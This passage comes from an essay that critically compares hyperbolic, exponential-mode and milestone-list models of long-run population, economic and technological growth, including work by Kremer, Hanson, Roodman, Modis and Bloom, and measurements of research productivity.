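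That is suggestive, but it is one ranking of four places, and a large continent has other advantages. The Old World, for example, had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The population densities fit Kremer's equation less well than the ranking does. To match the Old World's density, the equation needs an effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as the one in his regression. Even then, it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual density.

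The evidence that better technology increased population is stronger. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compares countries between the years 1 and 1500. Better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on income per person.

### A bend around 1700

Von Foerster's single hyperbola covers two thousand years. Yakovenko, a physicist, examined a longer record, from 10,000 BC to 2023, and found that one curve wasn't enough. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Then it began to rise above that line. Yakovenko describes this with

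dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. While N is small, the N/T term dominates and growth is exponential. As N increases, the N² term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. His fit to the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. An analyst in 1700 who used Yakovenko's data and method would thus have missed von Foerster's date by eleven centuries, which casts doubt on the claim that Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years.

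Around 1700, population growth became about four times faster than this curve implies. From then until 2000, the data follow a new hyperbola with its singularity in 2030. On Yakovenko's plot of 1/N against time, the points lie close to a straight line heading for zero until 2000, then turn away from it.

He attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000. I doubt fossil fuels could have started the change, because in 1700 coal was a minor fuel almost everywhere outside Britain, and half of the increase in carbon dioxide since then came after 1987. They may well have sustained the later growth, though.

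Yakovenko's forecast is even less well supported. To keep the population from becoming infinite, he replaces the hyperbola near its singularity with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. This symmetry comes from the formula he chose; data up to 2023 can't show how steep the fall will be. The peak is also probably too low. The World Bank's figure for 2023 was 8.062 billion, and at about 70 million more people a year, the population would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. Yakovenko acknowledges that the decline may come a decade or two later than his curve predicts.

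### Separate modes or one long acceleration

A bend like the one around 1700 raises the possibility that there was never one accelerating process at all. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, an economist's paper that he revised through 2000, describes history as a few long stretches of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson used world output, meaning the value of everything people produce, instead of population. In the simplest version of his model, total output is a sum of terms, and each term doubles at its own steady pace:

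x = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

In a sum of exponentials, a term with a short doubling time can start out too small to notice and still overtake all the others. The total's growth rate rises as this happens, then levels off near that term's rate. Because each term grows at a fixed rate, the total never reaches a singularity.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time in the sum | Doubling time in the blended version |
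|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4700 BC | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 1903 (2020 in the blended version) | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The mode that doubled every 58 years has no obvious meaning, and Hanson suspected it only smoothed the change from farming to industry. He preferred the blended version, which drops that mode and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. Both versions missed the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors Hanson's models, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only two or three.

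The blended version has since overestimated growth. It places the world around 2000 halfway through a slow change to a doubling time of 6.3 years, so the first doubling of the new century should have taken about 13 years. It took 19, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson also estimated that if growth changed mode again, and the acceleration were as large as the earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. In the abstract of a later version, which gives a doubling time in days, Hanson calls the evidence for this weak. It is weak, because the sample consists of only three changes: from hunting to farming, from farming to industry, and from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human numbers.

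In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) tried to explain growth as a single process, with irregularities due to chance. He modelled world output from 10,000 BC, when he put it at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices (4 million people at $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. In his equation, the growth rate can rise with output, but random shocks have lasting effects, so a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy to grow in the next. He ran the model many times. In one run the economy took off before 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000.

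Roodman's version of the feedback loop includes investment as well as population. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, machinery and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which triples each input from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold, to 36. The growth rate keeps rising as long as some output goes into better technology. This acceleration doesn't happen if technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of wealth, as in the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow.

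Roodman estimated b for world output at about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, ignoring the shocks. This acceleration is weaker than Kremer's but still ends in a singularity. Starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The estimated chance of avoiding infinite output was 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible.

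Roodman then tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations that started in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, random shocks wouldn't push several consecutive results in the same direction like this. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, as Hanson's modes imply, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long acceleration predicts.

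So 2047 isn't an ordinary forecast. In the technical paper behind the essay, Roodman (2020) takes the good fit as a sign that the human system is unstable, not that it is bound to keep rising. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

### Whether the early data can settle it

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data for most of history are too poor to choose between these accounts. In his view, Kremer's regressions show only that the growth rate has increased, which was already known, and not that it increased in step with population throughout history. Garfinkel also cited radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate surges of growth in different regions. He thought three exponential modes were the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but considered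 it more likely that growth before industry was irregular and hard to describe, and stayed below some rough maximum.

The output data can't serve as an independent check on the population data. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, based his estimates of early world output on Kremer's population figures. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong filled gaps in the income data using a simple relation between income and population growth that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950. Kremer's figures come largely from McEvedy and Jones, who wrote, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they did "not often" pull numbers "out of the sky."

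Kremer had anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors in the estimates work against his result. If historians put a population too low in one period, growth in the following period looks too high, so small populations appear to grow fast. The estimates for deep prehistory may be far off in percentage terms, but growth was so slow then that the error in the annual rate is tiny.

In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replied that growth accelerates whenever b is above 0, so rejecting b = 1, where the growth rate is exactly proportional to output, doesn't rule out acceleration. He also objected that a claim such as "growth was roughly proportional to size" can't be shown false unless someone specifies how large and how regular the errors may be. Kremer had at least checked his errors for patterns, which most others hadn't. But Roodman was open to the idea that growth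 had accelerated in episodes, and wrote in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that with data this bad, fancy mathematics may be no more useful than a loose verbal debate. Christiano, who also took part, thought a model with more adjustable parts should start with a lower probability. He provisionally accepted that the data can't show whether growth was already accelerating much before the Industrial Revolution.

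In the first table, population doubled six times between 3840 BC and 1565, in 900 years on average, almost exactly the pace of Hanson's farming mode. The first three doublings averaged 1,000 years and the last three 800, so growth may have accelerated somewhat, but with individual doubling times as different as 500 and 1,270 years, it is impossible to be sure. Von Foerster's hyperbola fits this period badly. It implies that the doubling that began around 3840 BC should have taken nearly 3,000 years, but it took about 1,010. In these figures, doubling times halve steadily only from about the tenth century onward.

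This favours episodes over a single smooth curve, but only as far as the estimates can be trusted. The long-run growth rate rose either way, so the choice between them matters more for forecasting. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that, if industry was a new mode of growth, a still faster one might follow. Under Hanson's account, it could arrive at any time and would barely show in the totals beforehand, since a fast-growing sector stays small until shortly before it dominates. If growth is hyperbolic, it should already be speeding up, and the slow growth since 1990 is evidence against that.

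### What the demographic transition did to the loop

Roodman puts the peak of world population growth at 2.1%, in 1968. The rate has since halved because birth rates fell, not because of famine or lack of space. Death rates had already fallen as countries grew richer, and demographers call the two declines together the demographic transition.

Kremer's fuller model produces such a turn without an outside cause. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to whatever technology allows. In the fuller version, population takes time to grow while technology improves faster and faster, so eventually population can't grow quickly enough to use up the gains, and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, more money means more surviving children, but above a certain level it tends to mean fewer, because parents give up more wages for time spent on children, women gain more from paid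 work, and parents spend more on educating each child. Once technology has raised income past that level, population growth falls and the feedback loop between population and technology stops.

Von Foerster and his colleagues expected that society would need a deliberate control, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring families down to just over two children. Average family size has fallen close to that figure, mostly without such a control. China imposed strict limits, but birth rates also fell in countries that never had any.

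Few forecasters now expect the population to double again, from 8 billion to 16 billion. According to Yakovenko, the United Nations' medium projection has it peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw (2026) reports a higher and earlier peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion, between 2067 and 2076. The model behind this estimate treats the period since the middle of the twentieth century as a separate phase, in which growth falls as population rises. In the earlier phase, growth had sped up, according to Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026).

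Since the demographic transition, rising output no longer automatically leads to more people, and so to more potential inventors. More people would still produce more ideas, and a richer world can train a larger share of its population as researchers and give them better equipment. Roodman's model keeps this last part of the loop. Growth in world output has accordingly slowed less than population growth, although output's latest doubling took 19 years, longer than the 15-year doubling time of Hanson's industrial mode.

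How technology advances once the population stops growing depends on how ideas build on one another. In Kremer's simple model, a constant population improves technology at a constant percentage rate, so growth would be exponential. He also considered a version by the economist Charles Jones, in which each improvement does less to speed up the next. In that version, the long-run growth rate of technology is proportional to the population growth rate. If the population stops growing, the percentage rate of progress falls towards zero and each doubling takes longer than the last, unless something else, such as AI, adds to the research workforce.

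## Do lists of historical milestones show the gaps shrinking or lengthening?

Population and output can in principle be counted, but technology as a whole has no unit, so some writers measure the time between its milestones instead. They list turning points such as the control of fire, writing and the steam engine, calculate the years between them, and fit a curve to the gaps. They can then look at the ratio of each gap to the one before it. A ratio that stays constant below 1 points to a singularity, while one that has risen above 1 means that the period of fastest change is over.

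The best-known lists come from Modis, who also criticized Kurzweil's idea of a "knee" in the exponential curve. Kurzweil used the lists to argue that a singularity is near, while Modis fits them with a curve on which change has already peaked.

### Kurzweil's charts and the hyperbolic fits

*The Singularity Is Near* has four milestone charts. *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, which lists the sources for one of them, says that the chart plots the number of years from each event to the next against how many years ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events lie near a straight line that falls towards the present, so the gaps get shorter. Another chart overlays fifteen lists of key events, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on one person's choices.

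Kurzweil didn't fit a formula to these events. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, did, following a method of the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov. He divided one by each gap, which gives a rate in milestones per year, and then looked for the singularity date that produced the closest fit. For the list Kurzweil took from Modis, he got

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

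where y is the rate and t the year. Since the exponent is almost exactly 1, each gap is about half the time that remains until 2029, and the gap ratio is about 0.51. Panov had published his own list of turning points, which starts with the origin of life. The same procedure gives 2027 for that one. In both cases R² is about 0.999.

Korotayev at first doubted Modis's and Panov's lists, with many complaints about which events they included and how they dated them. He changed his mind when he saw that the two lists gave nearly the same curve, though neither man knew of the other's work. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. The curve also resembles von Foerster's formula for population, which has a singularity in 2026. But Korotayev doesn't expect technology to speed up a thousandfold around 2029. Population stopped growing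 hyperbolically in the early 1970s, and he thinks the wider acceleration ended then too.

The estimated singularity dates vary widely despite the high R². A slide in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) puts the "Panov–Diakonov singularity" in 2004. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev) applies the same type of equation to the last 40,000 years. It divides that time into four systems of production, starting with hunting and gathering, splits each system into six phases, and counts every change of phase as a milestone. The fit has an R² of 0.99 and puts the singularity in the early 22nd century.

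A high R² is easy to get here because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since that event, whether that is two centuries or two billion years, so gaps and ages rise together on any long list. Suppose someone picked 27 ages at random between the Big Bang and 1995, with a date 10 to 100 years ago as likely as one 1 to 10 billion years ago. The gaps would still follow a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, with an R² of around 0.97.

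Korotayev gets an even closer fit, 0.999996, for events in the first few billion years after the Big Bang. For these events he measures time forward from the Big Bang instead of back from a future singularity, and the gaps lengthen. His method can therefore fit a slowdown as closely as an acceleration, depending on which events he uses and the point from which he measures time.

### Modis's bell curve

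Modis (2002) collected thirteen sets of milestones in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. They included timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a list by the chemistry Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which scales the history of the universe to one year. The thirteenth set was Modis's own. Together the sets had 302 dates, which he grouped into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

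He wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added to the world. No one has an agreed way to do that, so he started from a definition:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

A milestone is more important if it changes more, or if the world stays as it left it for longer. Modis then assumed that all 28 were equally important, because he had chosen only the greatest. If importance is a constant I, and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone, the complexity added is

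ΔC = I / ΔT

Complexity in this sense is the inverse of the gap between milestones, so when Modis writes that complexity will decline, he means that the gaps will lengthen.

He plotted ΔC against the milestone's number in the list, because on a calendar axis nearly everything would crowd against the right-hand edge. He tried an exponential and what he calls a logistic life cycle, the bell-shaped curve that shows how fast an S-curve is rising:

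ΔC = M·α / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))·(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

x is the milestone number, x₀ is the position of the peak, α sets the steepness and M is the total complexity that milestones will ever add. Long before the peak, the gap ratio is constant at e^(−α), or 0.46 with his values. It rises to 1 near the peak and then to 2.2, so the gaps lengthen afterwards as quickly as they had shrunk.

The curve called exponential in this comparison is exponential only in the milestone number. Each gap is 0.47 times as long as the one before, which makes the curve hyperbolic in calendar time. After the Internet, it gives gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 years and so on, which all add up to about 25 years.

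Modis reports a confidence level of 70% for the bell curve and 30% for the exponential. The bell curve peaks at milestone 27.89, around 1990, and puts the next three milestones in 2038, 2083 and 2152. Because the curve is symmetrical, he concluded that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis writes that the two curves fit the data about equally well except at the last gap. He counts 45 years from nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the Internet, whereas the exponential curve gives 29. But his sources were thinnest for the twentieth century. Of the thirteen lists he used, only Sagan's and his own reached it, and he added his own partly to make up for the shortage. He also had to assume the margins of error for milestones that appeared in only one list.

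A reviewer told Modis of a similar list of 13 events by Richard Coren. The bell curve fitted this list very well, but with a peak around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good, though fortuitous, agreement with the 1990 peak from his own list. A difference of 130 years is tiny over 15 billion years, but a peak in 1860 would mean that milestones had been coming further apart since then.

Modis has since added a physical argument in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using an example from the physicist Sean Carroll. Cream resting on coffee is simple to describe, and so is the final uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are complicated. Entropy, or disorder, increases throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis suggests that complexity behaves like the rate at which entropy grows, though he grants that this isn't rigorously true of every system.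 A cup of coffee is also a closed system, whereas the Earth takes in energy from the Sun. Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't show how far along this rise and fall we are.

He also points out that, on his fit, yearly population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before complexity did. A newborn takes about that long to start contributing, though he doesn't claim this as proof.

### Fourteen milestones from fire to AI

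The 2025 paper leaves out everything before humans and adds AI as the latest milestone. Modis assembled 128 events. Most came from Sagan's and Boyer's lists, a list he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only a handful of scientists contributed, most adding one or two events.

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates each milestone by the most prominent events in its cluster. The earlier paper also gives averages over whole clusters. The table's gap ratio compares the gap after a milestone with the gap before it.

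| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Gap ratio | Gap ratio, averaged dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | | |
| *Homo sapiens*, speech | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| First burials | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Agriculture, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
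| Classical thought, democracy | 2,536 | 1,121 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 287 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 46 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
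| AI, big data, social media | −23 (2023) | not yet known | | |

The gaps never lengthened. In the main dates, they shrank eleven times and stayed the same once, and each gap was on average 45% as long as the one before. The two equal gaps were both 46 years, but with the averaged dates they become 55 and 44 years, so the second is shorter.

The shrinking seems to have weakened. The first nine ratios average 0.40 and the last three 0.65. A constant ratio of 0.43 fits the logarithms of the 13 gaps well, with an R² of 0.98, but it would have put AI about 13 years after the Internet instead of 28. The gaps are also longer than a constant ratio would predict at both ends and mostly shorter in the middle, as they would be if the shrinking were weakening. Modis also writes that the compression of time has slowed recently.

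If the gaps are shrinking more slowly, several things could happen next. The gaps could keep getting shorter by a smaller proportion each time, as the doubling times of exp(c·t²) do, without ever reaching a singularity. They could settle at about 30 years. Or they could lengthen, as Modis forecasts. His curve allows only this last outcome, because it is bell-shaped and must fall after it rises.

In 2002, Modis had described something like a steady pace. He saw seven steps in his data, in each of which the rate of change rose and then levelled off. The latest began with the Renaissance, reached its midpoint around the industrial revolution, and was 90% complete a century ago. He wrote that complexity had grown at a high but fairly constant rate during the twentieth century. He drew the seven curves by eye, so they are only a suggestion. Still, a levelling-off is no less plausible than a bell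 curve, and he didn't fit a levelling-off curve to the whole list.

### How the forecasts have done

The exponential fit implies that milestones as great as the Internet should have come every few years since 2008. Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his 2002 article, lists three missing milestones, in 2008, 2015 and 2018. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* lists five, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. It adds two because their predicted dates had since passed, and its first date is a year later. The exponential fit failed badly on either count, since it implies that infinitely many milestones should have occurred by now.

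Korotayev's hyperbola is a little harder to dismiss. Taken literally, it puts milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026. A supporter could cite gene editing for 2012 and AI for 2024, while a skeptic could say that most of the dates match no milestone.

Modis's bell curve predicted a gap of 38 years before the next milestone. In the original paper he counted from the time of writing, which gave 2038, and in later papers he counted from the Internet in 1995, which gave 2033. He now says that the milestone was AI and that it arrived in 2023. That is ten years before the later date and about fifteen years after the exponential's, so the bell curve was closer. But the actual gap was 28 years, shorter than the bell curve predicted, so its error was in the direction of acceleration.

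In both Modis's 2002 fit and his new one, the curve peaks roughly ten years before he was writing. The first peak falls just before the Internet, and the second about 70% of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2015. The older gaps shrink so steadily that the curve can only bend near the end of the list, so the bend moves when the list grows, much as Kurzweil's knee does. This makes it hard to see why Modis thinks AI's arrival reinforces his conclusion that we are at the top of the curve.

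He now forecasts the next three milestones for 2050 to 2052, 2085 to 2092, and 2142 to 2163. The first would come 27 to 29 years after the AI milestone, practically the same as the gap before AI. So if the bell curve is right, the gaps will not be clearly longer until about 2085. A major milestone in the 2030s would be evidence against the bell curve much sooner.

Even the accuracy of the 2033 forecast depends heavily on how achievements are grouped into milestones. In 2020 Modis suggested that the milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In 2025 he gave AI its own milestone and moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the one around 2050. If he had kept the cluster together and waited, the forecast might have come out exactly right.

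### How memory and grouping make gaps

Modis himself has suggested that the acceleration could be an illusion. In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, he recalled being told that Facebook was as important as the Internet and should be on the list. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. Like Becker, he pointed to fading memory, which he thought could explain the exponential pattern by itself. He later recalled that the book's editor objected vehemently to the passage.

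If memory fades in proportion to age, the events people remember will be about evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of how long ago they happened. A list made in 1900 would then have shown the gaps between milestones shrinking towards 1900. Henry Adams described a similar pattern in 1909, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He divided history into phases, made each last the square root of the one before, and calculated that thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921, or perhaps in 2025.

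Modis replies to his own objection by arguing that the greatest milestones should survive in memory. He adds that his fit depends mainly on the six since the Renaissance, too short a period for anything that important to have been forgotten. This is reasonable as an answer to the worry about forgetting, but it also means that the forecast depends mainly on six events.

Memory can't explain all of the shrinking from 400,000 years to 28, either. Archaeologists have dug up tools spanning hundreds of thousands of years, and the tools change very slowly, so the long early gaps aren't simply periods whose major inventions have been forgotten. Population growth also suggests that some of the shrinking is real. But memory could distort how regularly the gaps shrink and the date at which they seem to vanish.

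The way the dates were grouped is at least as serious a problem. Modis turned 302 dates into 28 milestones by sorting them into time bins that widen geometrically into the past, chosen so that each would contain one cluster. If every bin is about twice as wide as the next and yields one milestone, the gaps between milestones will halve on average, whatever the events are. The crowding toward the present was already in the dates, since events at a steady rate would nearly all have fallen in the oldest few bins, but the binning made it look far more regular. Modis's bins can't explain why Panov's list fits a hyperbola so well, though anyone who has to cover four billion years with a few revolutions is likely to spread them in a similar way.

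Modis's milestone for modern physics combines electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane. The telephone dates from 1876 and the first powered flight from 1903, a gap of 27 years, which is almost as long as the gap between the Internet and AI milestones. If each of these inventions were a separate milestone, the gaps in the late nineteenth century would be only a few years, and everything since would look like a slowdown. Modis also combined social media with AI in the 2023 milestone, having rejected Facebook as a milestone in 2012. If he had given social media its own milestone in 2008, the last three gaps would be 46, 13 and 15 years, and the exponential fit's first forecast would have been right.

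The ancient dates change much more. In the 28-milestone list, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. In the 14-milestone list, the order is reversed, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. Such revisions hardly affect the forecast, but they show how wide the real uncertainty is. Modis bases his margins of error on the spread of dates within each cluster and doesn't estimate errors from the method itself.

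His assumption of equal importance has odd consequences too. It makes the Internet's contribution to complexity about 14,000 times that of fire, because the next milestone came 28 years after the Internet and 400,000 years after fire. It also means nobody can say how much complexity AI has added until the next milestone arrives. If AI turns out to be twice as important as the Internet and the next milestone comes in 2050, AI will have added about twice as much complexity as the Internet, and there will be no peak. Modis treats the two as comparable, but AI's importance is still disputed in 2026, so this is a guess.

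### Innovations per person

A longer list should depend less on individual choices. In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took thousands of innovations from a published chronology of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then fell, as did American patents per person after a peak early in the twentieth century. He concluded that technology was about 85% of the way to an economic limit.

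Modis agrees with Huebner that a decline is coming, but his curve peaks more than a century later than Huebner's. The futurist John Smart replied to Huebner that innovation was increasingly happening inside machines, where people don't notice it and chronologies don't record it. Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list was arbitrary, which is a fair complaint but also applies to Kurzweil's own charts.

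Huebner also divides by population, so his rate can fall even if the gaps between innovations stay the same. The world had nearly five times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so his rate would have fallen by about 80% if the number of innovations a year had stayed constant. His result could mean that it takes more people to produce each advance, but it doesn't show that advances are coming further apart.

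A chronology may also leave out important recent work, because an invention's importance can take decades to become clear. This would make the latest period look emptier than it was, as fading memory does for the distant past. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Milestone lists support Kurzweil's claim that change was far faster in the last few centuries than in the Stone Age, which few people dispute. They don't support a date for the singularity, because different lists and methods have put it anywhere from 2004 to the 22nd century. Modis has some evidence that the gaps are shrinking more slowly than before, but he can't infer a peak in the pace of change from a list on which no gap has yet been longer than the one before it. For a better test, researchers would have to set the rules for choosing and dating milestones before looking at the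 gaps, and have people who don't know the study's purpose rate the milestones' importance. Even then, with a new milestone only every 30 years or so, it would take most of a century to settle the argument.

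## Why might each advance be harder to reach than the last?

Progress can keep a steady pace even as each advance gets harder, as long as more and more people work on it. Jonathan Huebner found that the number of innovations per person had fallen, which hinted that advances were getting harder, but few of the people he counted were inventors. Economists have since measured research effort directly. In most of the fields they have studied, effort has grown many times over while the percentage rate of progress has stayed level or fallen. They disagree about whether ideas have become harder to find or whether the problem arises later, as inventions make their way into the economy.

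### How growing effort can hide rising difficulty

The standard model of research links the growth rate of technology to the effort behind it:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort (such as the number of researchers) and δ is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers achieve twice as much. If λ is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast the difficulty rises. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, β is 0, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever, and a growing number makes growth speed up. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that research had expanded enormously without growth speeding up, and he let β be positive.

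When S is fixed, this is the general growth equation from the first section with b = −β. A doubling that begins when technology is growing at rate g takes (2^β − 1)/(β·g), and the next one takes 2^β times as long.

Now let S grow at a constant rate n. Effort pushes the growth rate up by λn a year, and rising difficulty pulls it down by β times the growth rate itself. If technology grows quickly, difficulty outruns effort and growth slows. If technology grows slowly, effort gets ahead and growth picks up. The two balance at

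g = λn/β

and from then on every doubling takes the same time. A chart of A shows a perfect exponential, with no sign that anything is getting harder.

If λ = 1, β = 3 and the research workforce grows by 4.2% a year, technology grows by 1.4% a year and doubles about every 50 years. A workforce of 1,000 researchers at the start grows to 8,000 by the first doubling, 64,000 by the second and 512,000 by the third. If the workforce then stops growing, the fourth doubling takes 167 years and the fifth about 1,330. This slowdown could not be predicted from the technology's past growth alone, because the first three doublings all took the same time.

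When λ is 1, the equation also implies that, over long periods, A^β rises in proportion to all the research ever done. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then produces 1/β doublings of technology. Economists call 1/β the returns to research, r, and here it is one-third.

The argument so far assumes that technology does not affect the amount of research effort. If better technology produces more researchers, as it does in Kremer's model of population and may do through AI, growth can still speed up when β is positive.

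### Easy finds, lucky draws and longer training

The equation describes rising difficulty without explaining it. Perhaps the most familiar explanation is that researchers solve the easy problems first. They can often tell roughly which problems are easy to solve, so the ones they leave for later are harder on average. For example, Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that drug companies had discovered and launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970, and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s.

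Advances can also get harder to reach even when nobody knows which problems are easy. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random draws, each of which produces a technique of some quality. A technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far. The 10th draw has a 1 in 10 chance of doing that, and the 1,000th has a 1 in 1,000 chance. However many draws people have made, there is an even chance that the same number again will bring no improvement. If they make a constant number of draws each year, the gaps between improvements lengthen roughly in proportion to how long they have been searching.

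How much each improvement adds depends on how rare very good techniques are. If the share of techniques better than x falls in proportion to x^(−θ), the best of N draws is typically proportional to N^(1/θ), so doubling it takes 2^θ times as many draws in total. This is the research equation with λ = 1 and β = θ. If very good techniques are rarer still, as in the tail of a bell curve, the percentage gains also shrink. If there is a best possible technique, the search ends in a plateau.

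Real researchers don't draw blindly. A new theory or instrument can give them a new set of techniques to draw from, and β estimated from the old set is a poor guide to the new one.

The remaining explanation is that researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and there is more to learn each generation. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), looked for evidence of this in American patents. He reasoned that inventors could respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. One of his examples is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

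The patents fit the theory well. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, and rose in all 36 technical categories. To find out how old inventors were, Jones matched names and postcodes to a website of birth dates and got about 56,000 usable matches. Among those who first appeared between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to change field from one patent to the next.

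Jones found that in fields with a deeper stock of earlier patents, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but people made their first invention at about the same age as elsewhere, which the simple theory doesn't predict. He argues that people compare fields when choosing a career, so a field that demanded much longer training for the same income would attract nobody. Inventors in the deeper fields therefore specialise instead of training for longer.

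The measured effects are modest, though. At 0.66 years per decade, the age at which inventors start would rise by 6.6 years in a century, or about a sixth of a forty-year career. If each inventor worked on as many patents as before, the growth in team size between 1975 and 1999 would mean about a quarter fewer patents per person. Both effects are much smaller than the falls in research productivity that other economists report, unless narrow expertise also makes people much worse at having ideas, which is hard to measure. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that the age at which people produce notable inventions rose steadily over the past century, so the trend isn't confined to routine patents.

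### What eighteen times as many researchers bought

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurements. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so the same spending represents fewer researchers when wages rise.

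In the American economy as a whole, effective research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2010s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell slightly. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every 13 years. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

This alone doesn't prove that any particular kind of research got harder. A larger economy has more kinds of product, and if researchers spread out over them, each product could keep improving at the same pace with the same number of people. The total number of researchers would rise and the growth rate would stay the same, even though nobody's work had become less productive. Bloom and his co-authors tested this possibility by following single products for decades.

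Their main example was Moore's law, defined here as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To estimate what each doubling cost, the economists added up research spending by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers. It now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double chip density as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at a nearly constant pace, but research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

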